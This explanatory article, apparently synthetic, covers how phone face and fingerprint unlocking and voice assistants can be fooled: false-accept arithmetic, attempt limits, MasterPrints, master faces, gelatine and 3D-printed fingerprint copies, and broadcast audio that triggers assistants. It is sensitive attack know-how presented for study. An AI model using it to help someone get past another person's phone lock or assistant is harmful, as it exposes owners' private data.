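# Fooling phone unlocking and voice assistants when the attacker may use any input

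## How phones recognise their owner and how voice assistants wake

Biometric unlocking lets the owner open a phone with their face or fingerprint instead of a typed passcode. A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google's Gemini, carries out spoken requests on a phone or a smart speaker (a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection). Both use machine-learning models, which are programs that have learned from many examples to classify signals from the physical world. For example, one model checks whether a face belongs to the owner, and another checks whether a stretch of sound contains the phrase that starts the assistant.

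Sometimes the signal comes from a person who wants the model to get it wrong. A thief with a stolen, locked phone can hold anything in front of its camera, in private, for as long as the phone allows further tries. An advertiser can put an assistant's wake word and a request into the soundtrack of a television commercial, as Burger King did in 2017, to reach smart speakers in other people's living rooms. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) discusses both situations while examining which attacks on machine learning occur outside the laboratory. In the paper, the thief can use any input, while the advertiser may have to produce a sound that people in the room take for an innocent one.

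### Enrolment, capture and liveness detection

An owner sets up biometric unlocking by showing the phone their face in several poses or by touching the sensor repeatedly with a finger. The phone uses these captures to compute a template, a mathematical description that it compares with every later attempt. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, Apple devices store the template encrypted in the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the hardware, and it never leaves the device. A fingerprint template holds a map of the ridge angles, and the software discards the finer detail needed to rebuild the print.

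Each unlock attempt begins with a new capture, and what it records depends on the sensor. The simplest face unlock uses an ordinary front camera, which records a flat image. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to build a depth map, and also takes a flat infrared image. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* says the depth information protects against photographs, which lack it whether printed or shown on a screen. Infrared also lets Face ID work in the dark. PhoneArena's *No shade to Face ID* mentions in passing that face unlock on Google's Pixel 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S25 cannot.

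Apple now has both kinds of face unlock. Its first folding phone, the iPhone Duo of 2026, has no Face ID and relies on a fingerprint sensor in the side button, as MacRumors' *This Popular iPhone Feature Is Back After a Four-Year Hiatus* (2026) reported. A test version of the phone's software then added face unlock using the ordinary front camera. The setup screen, quoted in Engadget's *The iPhone Duo gets face unlock with the latest iOS 27 beta*, states that the feature "isn't as secure as Touch ID or Face ID". Apple has limited the feature to the lock screen, so payments and saved passwords still require a fingerprint, and it switches off after 45 minutes without use. In an informal trial, a photograph of the user's face did not unlock Engadget's phone, but a photograph is the crudest copy available, so the result is little evidence about better ones.

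Fingerprint readers come in three main types. An optical reader photographs the finger with light. A capacitive reader measures small electrical differences between the ridges, which touch its surface, and the valleys, which do not. An ultrasonic reader sends out sound pulses too high to hear and measures the echoes. Apple's Touch ID is capacitive, according to AppleInsider's *Touch ID*. Phone sensors are small and often capture only part of a fingerprint, so the software has to match partial prints.

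Between capture and comparison, the phone has to check whether the sensor has captured a copy instead of a real face or finger. A physical copy of a person's face or fingerprint is called a spoof, and technical standards call its use a presentation attack. Checks meant to tell a living face or finger from a spoof are called liveness detection, or presentation attack detection in the standards. *BRUTEPRINT* (Chen and He, 2023), a study of fingerprint security on phones, describes how these checks usually work for fingers. The software first subtracts fixed patterns that the screen or a screen protector leaves in the image. It then looks for outliers in texture and in the contrast between ridges and valleys, because artificial materials press and reflect differently from skin.

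According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Face ID uses a separate neural network that Apple has trained to spot photographs and masks. The camera also varies the order of its flat and depth captures at random and projects a dot pattern specific to the device, so replaying a recording of an earlier unlock should fail. Face ID also checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the phone, which protects a sleeping owner. Owners can turn this check off, and Apple's screen reader for blind users turns it off automatically.

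### The score, the threshold and two kinds of error

The software compares the new capture with the template and computes a similarity score *s*, and the phone accepts if *s* reaches a threshold *t*. A typed passcode is either right or wrong, but the owner's scores vary because nobody presses a sensor in quite the same way twice. Strangers' scores also vary. Most are far lower than the owner's, but a few are high because two people happen to produce similar captures. Where the owner's and strangers' scores overlap, no value of *t* can accept every attempt by the owner and reject every attempt by a stranger.

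The false accept rate (FAR) is the probability that the system accepts a randomly chosen stranger (*s* ≥ *t*). The false reject rate is the probability that it rejects a genuine capture from the owner (*s* < *t*). Raising *t* lowers the FAR but raises the false reject rate, so a phone maker has to choose a balance between them. Only a better sensor or a better matching model improves both. Android's requirements for phone makers pair a FAR of 1 in 50,000 with a false reject rate of 10 per cent, and a phone with those rates rejects its owner far more often than it accepts a stranger.

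Chen and He describe how testers commonly check such a figure for fingerprints. Testers collect 50 images from each of four fingers of 24 people, 96 fingers in all, and compare each finger's images with the templates of all the other fingers. This gives (96 − 1) × 50 × 96 = 456,000 false claims of identity, of which a sensor that meets the 1 in 50,000 standard may accept at most nine. The comparisons come from only 24 people, and none involves a forgery.

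Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* currently gives figures of the same kind: the probability that a random person could unlock a device is less than 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID and less than 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017), written for the first phone with Face ID, put the Face ID figure at "approximately" 1 in 1,000,000. Each extra template gives a stranger another chance to match, so the risk rises to as much as 1 in 10,000 with five enrolled fingers and 1 in 500,000 with two enrolled appearances of a face. Apple says a false Face ID match is more likely for twins, siblings who look like the owner, and children under 13, whose features may not yet be distinct enough. It is more likely still if the owner has allowed unlocking with a face mask on. Apple gives no number for these cases and advises worried users to rely on a passcode.

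The false accept rate (FAR) and false reject rate measure accuracy on random inputs and don't account for an active attacker, such as a thief with a spoof (Google, 2018). Android therefore uses a separate measure, the spoof acceptance rate (SAR), which is how often a system accepts a spoof of the real owner, and sorts unlocking systems into security classes partly by it. SAR can be much higher than FAR. If the matching model gives a copied fingerprint the same scores as the real finger, the copy passes matching as often as the owner does, however small the FAR. At a false reject rate of 10 per cent, that is nine times in ten, and only liveness detection could then stop the copy from unlocking the phone.

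The attempt limit restricts both guessing and trial and error. Apple's devices allow five failed matches and then require the passcode. If five different strangers each tried one finger on a phone with a single enrolled print, their combined chance of unlocking it at Apple's stated rate would be below about 1 in 10,000. The phone also requires the passcode after a restart, after 48 hours without an unlock, and after a remote lock command from the owner, which limits the time a thief has.

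This fallback relies on the encryption of the phone's data. While biometric unlocking is active, the Secure Enclave keeps the keys needed to decrypt the data in wrapped form, along with another key that a successful face match releases to unwrap them. After five failed matches, or when one of the time limits expires, the Secure Enclave discards that unwrapping key. The owner's face then can't unlock the phone until someone enters the passcode.

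Typing the passcode can also change the template. If Face ID rejects a face that nearly matched and someone immediately enters the correct passcode, the phone captures the face again and temporarily adds the capture to the stored data. This lets Face ID adapt to changes such as a new beard, but a similar-looking relative who knows the passcode could, in principle, shift the template towards their own face.

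### From wake word to action

A voice assistant waits for a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "OK Google", before it processes speech as a request. Apple has published a detailed account of how Siri detects its wake phrase. On Apple's mobile devices, a low-power processor continuously analyses sound from the microphone and discards whatever does not resemble the phrase. A small neural network estimates which part of the phrase, if any, each short slice of sound belongs to. The 23 possible states are three for each of seven speech sounds, one for silence and one for background noise. A second calculation combines the estimates from successive slices into a single score for the whole phrase.

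This first detector also needs a threshold, which Apple sets so that it misses few genuine calls but accepts many false ones. A larger model then checks the accepted sounds more strictly, but some false ones still get through. Apple's examples of risky words are "seriously", said by the phone's owner, and "cereal", said by somebody else.

After the wake word, speech recognition turns the rest of the utterance into text. In Apple's older article *Hey Siri*, remote servers did most of this work and interpreted the request, but newer Apple devices can recognise speech themselves. At this stage, Siri also checks whether the speech was meant for it. One version of this check uses the alternative transcriptions the recogniser considered. A clear request such as "what time is it?" tends to leave few alternatives, while noise or a conversation across the room leaves many. If the utterance passes,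 the assistant interprets the text as a request and carries it out, for example by setting a timer or sending a message.

Voice match checks whether the speaker sounds like an enrolled user. It has the same structure as a face unlock. The owner of an iPhone reads out five sample phrases, and the phone computes a statistical description of the voice from them. It turns each later call to the assistant into a point in what Apple's engineers call a speaker space, where recordings of one person lie close together, and measures the distance to the enrolled examples. If the distance is small enough, the phone accepts the speaker as its owner.

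Apple introduced this step to reduce false triggers from other people, a more modest aim than keeping out an impostor. Voice match might well stop an actor in a commercial. A recording of the owner is harder to exclude this way because it contains the same voice as the enrolled examples. For voice unlocking, Android defines a spoof as a recording of the user saying "Ok, Google". It has a separate measure for live mimicry, the imposter acceptance rate.

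### What language models change

By late 2026, Amazon, Apple and Google had rebuilt their assistants around large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Amazon's Alexa+, which is available to all its US customers, runs on models from Amazon and Anthropic. Google's Gemini is replacing Google Assistant on speakers and displays. Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026, but not at first in China or on iPhones in the European Union.

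"Hey Siri" still starts Siri AI and "Hey Google" still starts Gemini, but follow-up requests don't always need the wake word. Jungco (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home Now Lets You Talk Without Saying ‘Hey Google’* that Google's Continued Conversation feature keeps the microphone active for a few seconds after each reply. During those seconds, the wake-word detector no longer filters speech, so the assistant relies on software that tries to separate requests from household chatter. Google says it has improved this software, and that once a household enables the feature, it works for everyone in the house, including guests. Alexa+ users can also keep talking after saying "Alexa" once, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

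Assistants now accept looser phrasing as well. Google's *Gemini for Home* contrasts the "rigid, specific commands" of the old assistant with free conversation, and an assistant that understands loose phrasing from its owner will presumably understand it from a television too. The largest change is in what an assistant can do once it accepts a request, including one it accepts by mistake. Apple (2026) describes an assistant that searches a user's messages, emails and photos, reads what is on the screen and acts across apps. One example request in MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* is for a door code that a friend has sent by text message. Amazon says that Alexa+ can work across tens of thousands of services and devices.

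### Adversarial examples in the broad sense

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning system err. Much of the research uses the term only for a small change to an input that the system had handled correctly. Gilmer and colleagues trace this narrower use to early work by Szegedy and colleagues, who altered images too slightly for a person to notice and still changed the model's label. Gilmer and colleagues use the broader definition from Goodfellow and colleagues, which covers any input that an adversary supplies to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an earlier input. Hand-written rules and human guards can be fooled in this way too, not only neural networks.

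A mask of the phone's owner is an adversarial example because someone designed it to fool the phone, even though they didn't make it by altering a picture the phone had already classified. If the owner's sister unlocks the phone because the two look alike, that is an ordinary false accept, since she designed nothing. It is also an ordinary false accept when someone says "cereal" and accidentally wakes another person's phone.

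With the television advertisement, the assistant's speech recognition may transcribe the actor's words perfectly, but the assistant mistakes them for a request from someone in the house.

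## Theory and simulation: attackers who may submit any input

How hard it is to cause such an error depends on which inputs the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues describe attacks as games between an attacker and a defender, and distinguish five rules for the attacker's choice of input.

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with a change that no person could detect | A stop sign altered invisibly so that a self-driving car misreads it |
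| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that leaves its content intact | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed to escape a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real, ordinary input | A television advertisement that gives a voice assistant a command |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries certain content | A spam email that still has to deliver its advertisement |
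| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A false face shown to a stolen phone |

A perturbation changes an input that the attacker did not choose, such as the stop sign at a particular junction, whereas a spammer can write the whole email from scratch.

The attacker's aims and knowledge matter too. A thief needs the phone to make one specific error, mistaking the thief for its owner, whereas someone streaming a pirated match can use any verdict that lets the stream continue. Some attackers know every detail of the model, but a thief with a locked phone can only submit inputs and see whether it opens, and the phone limits how often the thief can try.

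Unlocking a stolen phone counts as an unconstrained attack because nobody is watching, so the thief can use an object that no person would take for a face. The thief still has to make a physical object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat limits on what an attacker can build separately from limits on what an onlooker would accept. They contrast the phone with a building where cameras look for banned visitors and guards look for odd behaviour. A disguise there has to pass for a real face, so the attack is non-suspicious, though it would be unconstrained without the guards.

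The voice assistant is harder to classify. Suppose an advertisement or a voicemail contains a command to switch off a home security system. Gilmer and colleagues count this as a non-suspicious attack only if someone is in the room to hear the sound and the assistant gives no spoken reply. In an empty room, the attacker can play any noise, however strange. If the assistant announces what it has done, the listener finds out anyway, so making the audio sound innocent gains the attacker little. They concede that real assistants may not meet these conditions. The reply condition is also debatable, because a listener who hears the assistant speak may still not work out what triggered it.

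### The cheapest way in

Gilmer and colleagues use these distinctions to argue that much of the research on adversarial examples had prepared for the wrong attacker. An attacker wants a result, such as a crashed car or an open phone, and will pick the easiest method that produces it. It is easier to knock over a stop sign, which takes no expertise and works in any light, than to alter it subtly in a way that may fail when the light or the camera angle changes. Similarly, someone who has to pass both a face recognition system and a guard would rather wear a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both, than patterned glasses that fool only the system.

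Gilmer and colleagues' next premise is that real attackers rarely need an undetectable change. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need one and found none. Subtlety might make an attack easier to deny or let it go on for longer, but attackers who couldn't manage it would have other ways to succeed. This premise is the most open to challenge, because it rests on their own 2018 search and they call their scenarios sketches. A single convincing example would weaken it.

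Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who needs, or is limited to, very small changes. In these papers, the attacker receives a randomly drawn input *x* and may submit *x* + *δ*, where the size of *δ* is at most a small limit *ε*. The researchers reported how often the model still erred. The usual measures of size are poor guides to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it counts as a large change because it alters so many pixel values.

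A defence against small changes could still be useful if it also protected against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using the best defence then known for it. That defence was designed for attacks that change each pixel by no more than a set amount. Other researchers had failed to break it within that limit, but some had fooled it with changes that were small by other measures. Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of each picture, which left the digit readable, and the defence failed every time. They also tried drawing a random line across the pictures, which required no knowledge of the model, and half the time this caused an error within six tries. The test shows that protection against small changes need not extend to larger ones, though MNIST is too simple a problem to show that every such defence fails.

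If these premises hold, a defence against tiny changes may not stop the attacks that real attackers would use. The thief with the stolen phone has no original picture to preserve, so there is little reason to expect a model hardened against slight changes to photographs to resist a mask as well. The remedy may lie outside the model. Gilmer and colleagues mention the depth map that Face ID uses alongside a flat image, and a notification whenever an assistant receives a voice command. The second idea comes from research on hidden voice commands, which assistants can understand but people cannot.

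### Trying ordinary inputs until one works

Some defences against small changes also made the model err more often on unaltered inputs, which helps an attacker who makes no changes. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs, such as the examples that researchers set aside for testing, until the model misjudges one. They give the example of an app that reports whether a photograph shows a hot dog. People with no apparent expertise fooled it with pictures of a traffic cone, a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. For a fingerprint sensor, the ordinary inputs are strangers' fingers, and the attack amounts to guessing.

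Gilmer and colleagues infer that a model should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the input space, the set of all inputs the attacker may submit. But one of them, Ian Goodfellow, writes in a separate passage of the same paper that he thinks this volume is usually irrelevant. To judge security, he asks whether errors are easy to find, whether different models share them and whether an attacker can repeat them. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which uses the model's parameters to calculate one change to each input. The resulting inputs fill no volume, just as a line on a page has no area, yet most undefended models misjudge them with very high probability.

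Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculated how much an attacker gains by repeating an input that works. If a model misjudges 2 per cent of ordinary inputs, an attacker needs 50 tries on average to find a mistake. If the model never changes, the attacker can then submit that input repeatedly, and about 99.5 per cent of 10,000 submissions will be errors. To keep errors down to 5 per cent over those 10,000 submissions, the ordinary error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, and a longer attack would still push errors above 5 per cent. Adding randomness to the answers doesn't solve the problem, since the attacker can look for an input that the model gets wrong more often than right. Goodfellow suggests models that keep changing while in use, though he offers this as a research direction and not as a practical security measure.

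Being able to practise helps attackers greatly. Goodfellow considers a guarded entrance with face recognition, where an attacker who tests disguises at the door risks arrest with each failure. If the same system is on sale, the attacker can buy a copy, test disguises in private and arrive with one that works. By this reasoning, an advertiser could buy a smart speaker, try soundtracks on it until one works, and broadcast that one to every home with the same device.

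A thief can also buy a second phone and use it to practise getting past liveness detection, but only the stolen phone holds the victim's template, so only that phone can show whether an input matches its owner. The thief needs to succeed just once, so for a single stolen phone, the error rate and the number of tries matter more than whether an error is repeatable. Repeatability matters again if one input can open many people's phones.

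### Guessing against an attempt limit

Chen and He give a formula for a thief who tries one random fingerprint after another. Let *r* be the number of fingers the owner has enrolled and *n* the number of tries. Each try succeeds with a probability of about *r* × FAR, so it fails with a probability of 1 − *r* × FAR. If the tries are independent, all of them fail with a probability of (1 − *r* × FAR)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

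success = 1 − (1 − *r* × FAR)^*n*

The table applies the formula to the highest rates that Apple states for its devices. For Face ID, *r* is the number of enrolled appearances.

| Enrolled on the phone | Chance per try | Chance within five tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finger | 1 in 50,000 | about 0.01% | about 34,700 |
| Five fingers | 1 in 10,000 | about 0.05% | about 6,900 |
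| One face | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.0005% | about 693,000 |

With one enrolled finger and a limit of five tries, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of unlocking a phone. A thief would need to steal about 6,900 phones for an even chance of opening one of them. Without the limit, the attack would probably work within a day, since at one try a second, the 34,700 tries needed for an even chance would take less than ten hours. BrutePrint, the attack that Chen and He built, therefore depends on getting round the limit.

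Real tries are not independent, however. Pressing the same stranger's finger on the sensor five times is closer to one try than to five. Owners also differ in how easily strangers match them. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) uses the traditional biometric terms "lambs" for people whom others can easily impersonate and "wolves" for people who are good at impersonating others. If the owner isn't a lamb, thousands of random fingers may all fail. For both reasons, an even chance of unlocking a typical phone probably takes more than 34,700 tries.

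The figure for five tries doesn't depend on independence in the same way, because the chance that at least one try succeeds can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Five randomly chosen strangers therefore can't, on average, do better than 5 × 1/50,000, or 0.01 per cent, even if their results are related. To do better, the thief needs inputs that are more likely to match than a random finger. The obvious choice is a copy of the owner's finger, and each extra try with one raises the chance of success far more than an extra try with a stranger's finger. A thief who knows nothing about the owner might instead use a print designed to match as many people as possible.

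### Fingerprints that match many people

Phones often store several partial impressions of each enrolled finger and accept a match with any of them. To examine the risk this creates, Roy, Memon and Ross looked in *MasterPrint* (2017) for partial prints that match unusually many people by chance. They defined a MasterPrint as one that matches at least 4 per cent of the other prints in a sample. According to Michigan State University's *Can mobile phones be secured with a fingerprint?*, they ran commercial matching software on 8,200 partial prints and found an average of 92 MasterPrints in each random batch of 800, compared with one in a sample of 800 full fingerprints.

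They then simulated an attacker with five tries. *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019) reports that the five best MasterPrints matched 26.46 per cent of users in a dataset from a capacitive sensor and 65.2 per cent in an optical dataset. The threshold allowed a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, according to an extract from the study in Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017). The false match rate is the probability that the software wrongly matches prints from two different fingers in a single comparison.

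The number of stored impressions explains much of the gap between the two results. Each finger had about 80 impressions in the optical set, cut from full prints, and 12 in the capacitive set, which *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) later reused. If each comparison independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false match, five random prints would match about 6 per cent of users with 12 impressions and about 33 per cent of users with 80. On that estimate, the MasterPrints did more than four times as well as chance in the capacitive set, but only about twice as well in the optical set, which produced the 65 per cent result.

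Choosing the stored impressions more carefully may therefore help, and *MasterPrint Attack Resistance* (Roy, Memon and Ross, 2019) proposes an automatic way to do it. Michigan State University also lists other remedies, including sharper small sensors and matching software that uses skin texture as well as the points where ridges end or fork.

The artificial MasterPrints of 2017 were only templates, or lists of those points, and an attacker can't present a template to a sensor. Bontrager and colleagues instead generated complete images. They trained a neural network to produce realistic partial prints, then searched its output for images that matched as many people as possible. The search used half of the 720 subjects in the capacitive set and a commercial matching program called VeriFinger. They then tested the prints on the other half of the subjects, and also with two matching programs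 not used in the search. The table shows the share of people in that second half whom a single print matched in one try.

| False match rate | VeriFinger (used in the search) | Bozorth3 | Innovatrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.67% | 31.39% | 25.28% |
| 0.1% | 22.50% | 2.78% | 3.61% |
| 0.01% | 1.11% | 0.00% | 0.83% |

At a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, the new print matched 22.5 per cent of people, far more than the 6.6 per cent matched by a single MasterPrint made with the earlier method. At 0.01 per cent, it matched only four of the 360 people. Bontrager and colleagues thought such a strict setting was unlikely in practice because it would inconvenience owners. Android's limit of 1 in 50,000 is five times stricter than that, and it applies to a comparison with everything the phone has stored for a finger, not with one impression.

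The prints also lost most of their advantage on unfamiliar software. Bontrager and colleagues describe the result on Bozorth3 as around 30 times better than an average fingerprint, but they compare the 2.78 per cent of people matched with the 0.1 per cent match rate for a single comparison. Each person had 12 stored impressions, so a random print would have matched about 1.2 per cent of people if the comparisons were independent. On that basis, the generated print did only two or three times better than chance on either unfamiliar program.

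### Faces that match many people

Like voice match, face recognition turns each sample into a point in a space. This space has many dimensions, and the system accepts two pictures as the same person if their points are close enough. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) reports that people are not spread evenly through the space, so a face in a crowded region may be close enough to match many of them. Researchers call a face that matches many people a master face.

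Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, searched for master faces much as Bontrager and colleagues had searched for master fingerprints. They used one picture of each of 5,749 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection. They ran the search on 4,038 of these people and tested the result on the other 1,711. They attacked three face recognition models, setting the threshold for FaceNet and SphereFace to give a FAR of about 0.1 per cent and using the recommended threshold for Dlib. A single face matched between 17 and 22 per cent of the unseen people, depending on the model.

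Sets of nine faces matched 44 per cent of the whole dataset with FaceNet and SphereFace, and 64 per cent with Dlib. These larger figures are weaker evidence because the search for the nine faces used all 5,749 people, which left nobody new to test them on. Nine tries are also more than the five that Apple allows. The mix of people in the dataset also affected the results. Many of the master faces looked old, and Shmelkin and colleagues suggest that the dataset's white men over 60 vary less than its younger groups, so one face can match more of them.

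Finding a crowded region of the model's space is easier than making a face that the model places there. With Dlib, Shmelkin and colleagues found nine points in that space that would have matched about 92 per cent of the people. When they turned those points directly into pictures, Dlib detected a face in only two of the nine, and none matched more than about 2 per cent of the people.

Terhörst and colleagues tested whether master faces work on models other than those used to find them. Using six newer models, they compared the master faces published by Shmelkin and colleagues and by another team with more than 50,000 pictures from three datasets. At a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, the faces matched on average between 0.01 and 0.31 per cent of people, and their similarity scores were close to those between ordinary strangers. The master faces did no better on LFW, although both teams had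 used much of it in their searches, so the failure seems to be due more to the change of model than to the change of people.

Terhörst and colleagues also calculated the largest share of people that one master face could match if a model separated everybody perfectly, so that no two people matched each other. In their illustration, a master face could match 12.5 per cent of people in two dimensions and 7.5 per cent in three. As dimensions increase, the number of people who fit into the space grows exponentially, much faster than the number one face can match, so the share becomes tiny at the 128 or 512 dimensions that models commonly use. This is a rough guide at best, since the researchers solved the problem only for three to ten dimensions and extrapolated from there, and no real model separates people perfectly.

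These results show that existing master faces transfer badly to other models. Terhörst and colleagues didn't run a search aimed at the newer models, so those models may still be vulnerable to one. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), a follow-up to the work of Shmelkin and colleagues, reports that fewer than ten faces matched a considerable share of people on each of six leading models.

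*Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) later tested FaceNet under the same conditions, with the same 5,749 people and the same FAR of 0.1 per cent. The researchers made nine faces from one photograph of Albert Einstein. To a human viewer, the nine looked identical, but they matched different people in the dataset, and the paper describes their combined coverage as state of the art. An attacker can therefore choose whose face the master faces resemble. But FaceNet dates from 2015, so the test is not evidence that master faces now transfer to newer models.

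### From a match in a dataset to an unlocked phone

All these results count matches between files on a computer, and a phone would apply a much stricter threshold. Most of the figures above assume a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000, while Android's limit for fingerprints is 1 in 50,000 and Apple's figure for Face ID is less than 1 in 1,000,000. The DeepMasterPrints results show how quickly matches disappear as the threshold rises. But scaling these results down wouldn't give a success rate for phones, because false match rates describe ordinary strangers, not inputs designed to match many people.

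The attacker would also need access to the phone's matching model or to one that behaves very similarly. Each search by Shmelkin and colleagues scored 26,400 candidate faces by comparing each one with thousands of people. A locked phone allows five tries, compares each face only with its owner's, and shows only whether it matched.

The attacker must then turn the image into something the phone's sensor will accept, and liveness detection may reject it even if it would match. Roy and colleagues stressed that their work was a simulation, although they were seriously concerned about better ways of turning digital MasterPrints into physical objects. Shmelkin and colleagues suggested animating a master face with deepfake software to get past liveness detection, but left this for future work.

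An animated face on a flat screen would still lack the depth that Face ID measures. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* addresses part of that problem with faces that matched 40 to 50 per cent of people on two systems that recognise faces by their three-dimensional shape. The researchers used software to predict depth from generated pictures, so an attacker would still have to make a physical mask that matches as well and passes for living skin.

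## Laboratory attacks on fingerprint and face unlocking

Most researchers who have tried to unlock real phones have used a copy of the owner's finger or face, and much depends on how they got it. An owner who presses a finger into a mould gives the attacker far more information than a thief can expect to have. A print left on a drinking glass gives less, and in some experiments the attacker knew nothing about the owner.

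### Gelatine fingers from willing owners

Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) pointed out in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* that hardly anyone had then published tests of fingerprint systems against artificial fingers, and that proposals for liveness detection appeared only in patents. They made moulds of their subjects' fingers and cast thin gelatine copies from the moulds. Down To Earth's *Fallible Detective* (2002) reported hundreds of trials by five people on 11 devices. According to a news report on the Information Security News mailing list, the technique defeated 11 commercial readers with about 10 dollars' worth of ingredients.

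The owners cooperated, so the experiment tested the fingerprint readers, not a thief's ability to obtain a print. A reader that rejects a copy made with the owner's help will probably reject a worse copy too. If it accepts the copy, its security depends on how hard the print is to obtain.

Vance Bjorn, chief technology officer of the fingerprint company Digital Persona, said in the same news report that little of this surprised him except the claim that it was easy. He described it as "a fairly elaborate process which worked in a lab environment" and said that makers had many countermeasures. Later experiments on phones have not settled how easy such attacks are, since most succeeded but most also took skill.

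### Touch ID and a print on glass

In September 2013, shortly after Apple released the iPhone 5s with its new Touch ID sensor, the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club (2013) announced that it had unlocked one with a fake finger. The club made the fake from a photograph of a fingerprint left on glass, so it didn't need a mould of the finger itself. Starbug, who carried out the experiments, said that Apple's sensor merely had a higher resolution than earlier ones, so the fake needed a higher resolution too.

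The club later said that the method it first described was "somewhat unreliable" because the copy's ridges were too shallow. It switched to another method based on the same principle and released a longer video. Its statement includes no success rate for either method.

iMore's *Touch ID fooled* describes the first video, which lasts a minute. Someone enrols an index finger on a newly set-up iPhone, covers the middle finger with a thin film that presumably carries the index finger's print, and unlocks the phone. The phone had never enrolled the middle finger, so the film must have supplied the match. But the attacker and the owner were the same person, who knew which finger to copy and could leave as clear a print as the work required. A thief has to find a usable print of the right finger.

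The club concluded that nobody should use fingerprints to secure anything, because people leave them everywhere and cannot change them. Both points are true of every fingerprint sensor, however good. Whether they make a fingerprint lock useless to an ordinary owner depends on how often a copy works within the five tries that Apple allows, which one video of a successful attack cannot show.

### Twenty tries per device

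In 2020, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment company Cisco, tried to measure success rates. In *Phone, computer fingerprint scanners can be defeated with 3-D printing*, Rascagneres and Ventura tested phones, laptops, a padlock and two encrypted USB drives. They deliberately kept their budget low, reasoning that a government could do anything they could do with little money.

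They obtained prints in three ways, each representing a different attacker. First, they took a mould directly from the finger, as someone might do with an unconscious or drunk victim. Second, they used images from a fingerprint reader, which a border post or private security company might collect. Third, they photographed a print left on a glass. The direct mould worked best and also served as their control.

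The Talos researchers made 20 tries on each device with their best copy and report an average success rate of about 80 per cent. This is more likely the average share of successful tries on the devices that a copy opened at least once than the share of devices beaten. ID Tech Wire's *Talos researchers explore limits of mobile fingerprint biometrics* suggests the second reading, because it explains that the researchers counted a device as beaten if at least one of the 20 tries succeeded. But Chen and He count eight beaten devices out of 13, or 62 per cent.

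The difference matters a great deal to a thief with five tries. If each try succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is more than 99.9 per cent. If a copy works only once in 20 tries, that chance is about 23 per cent. Rascagneres and Ventura favour the first view, saying that an attacker would very probably unlock any of the tested devices before it asked for a passcode, but this can't apply to the devices they never unlocked.

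Fingerprint copies failed to unlock any of five Windows laptops, though they unlocked a MacBook Pro in 95 per cent of tries. Windows compares the prints in the operating system, and Rascagneres and Ventura think this explains why all five laptops gave the same result. Both USB drives and one phone, the Samsung A70, also rejected every copy. But the A70 accepted real fingers much less often than the other devices did, so it may have resisted copies partly by being stricter with all fingerprints.

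None of the three types of phone sensor was clearly safest. The researchers' attacks worked best against ultrasonic sensors, the newest type, but they tested too few devices to tell whether the sensor or the software was responsible. They also claimed that fingerprint security on phones had weakened since 2013, but the evidence is thin because the Chaos Computer Club's demonstration provides no earlier success rate to compare with theirs.

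The devices also differed in how many tries they allowed. Apple's phones stopped the researchers after five failures. Samsung's imposed a 30-second wait after every five and required the passcode only after 50, which Rascagneres and Ventura considered far too many. An Honor phone still accepted tries after more than 70. A copy that works once in 20 tries would probably fail on an iPhone, but would open a Samsung phone within 50 tries about 92 per cent of the time.

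Making the copies was the hard part, because a copy slightly too large or too small failed completely. The researchers made more than 50 moulds over several months before they got the size right. They concluded that nobody with their method and budget could produce a copy quickly on demand. At the GeekPwn hacking contest in 2019, a team from the Chinese technology company Tencent had opened three phones with a copy made from a print on a glass. The team said this took 20 minutes and equipment worth about 200 euros, according to a Forbes article that Rascagneres and Ventura cite. But the team published no method, so it is unclear how much preparation came before those 20 minutes.

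### Unlocking without a copy

In 2019, the owner of a Samsung Galaxy S10 discovered by accident that other people's fingers could unlock it through a silicone screen cover. The phone reads fingerprints through its display, and the texture of some covers and screen protectors interfered with the reading. Chen and He attribute the fault to the software's template updates, which under certain conditions added images captured through the protector to the owner's stored print. A stranger's finger pressed on the same protector could then match the stored texture, whatever its ridges looked like.

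The fault shows that a false accept rate measured under test conditions may not apply to a phone in everyday use. Testers press bare fingers on a bare screen, which would not reveal a protector that makes every finger match. The fault was of limited use to thieves, however. Chen, Yu and Zhai (2023) point out in *InfinityGauntlet* that it depended on the protector having already triggered an unnecessary template update. A thief would therefore have to steal a phone on which this had happened without the owner knowing. Samsung corrected the fault with a software update.

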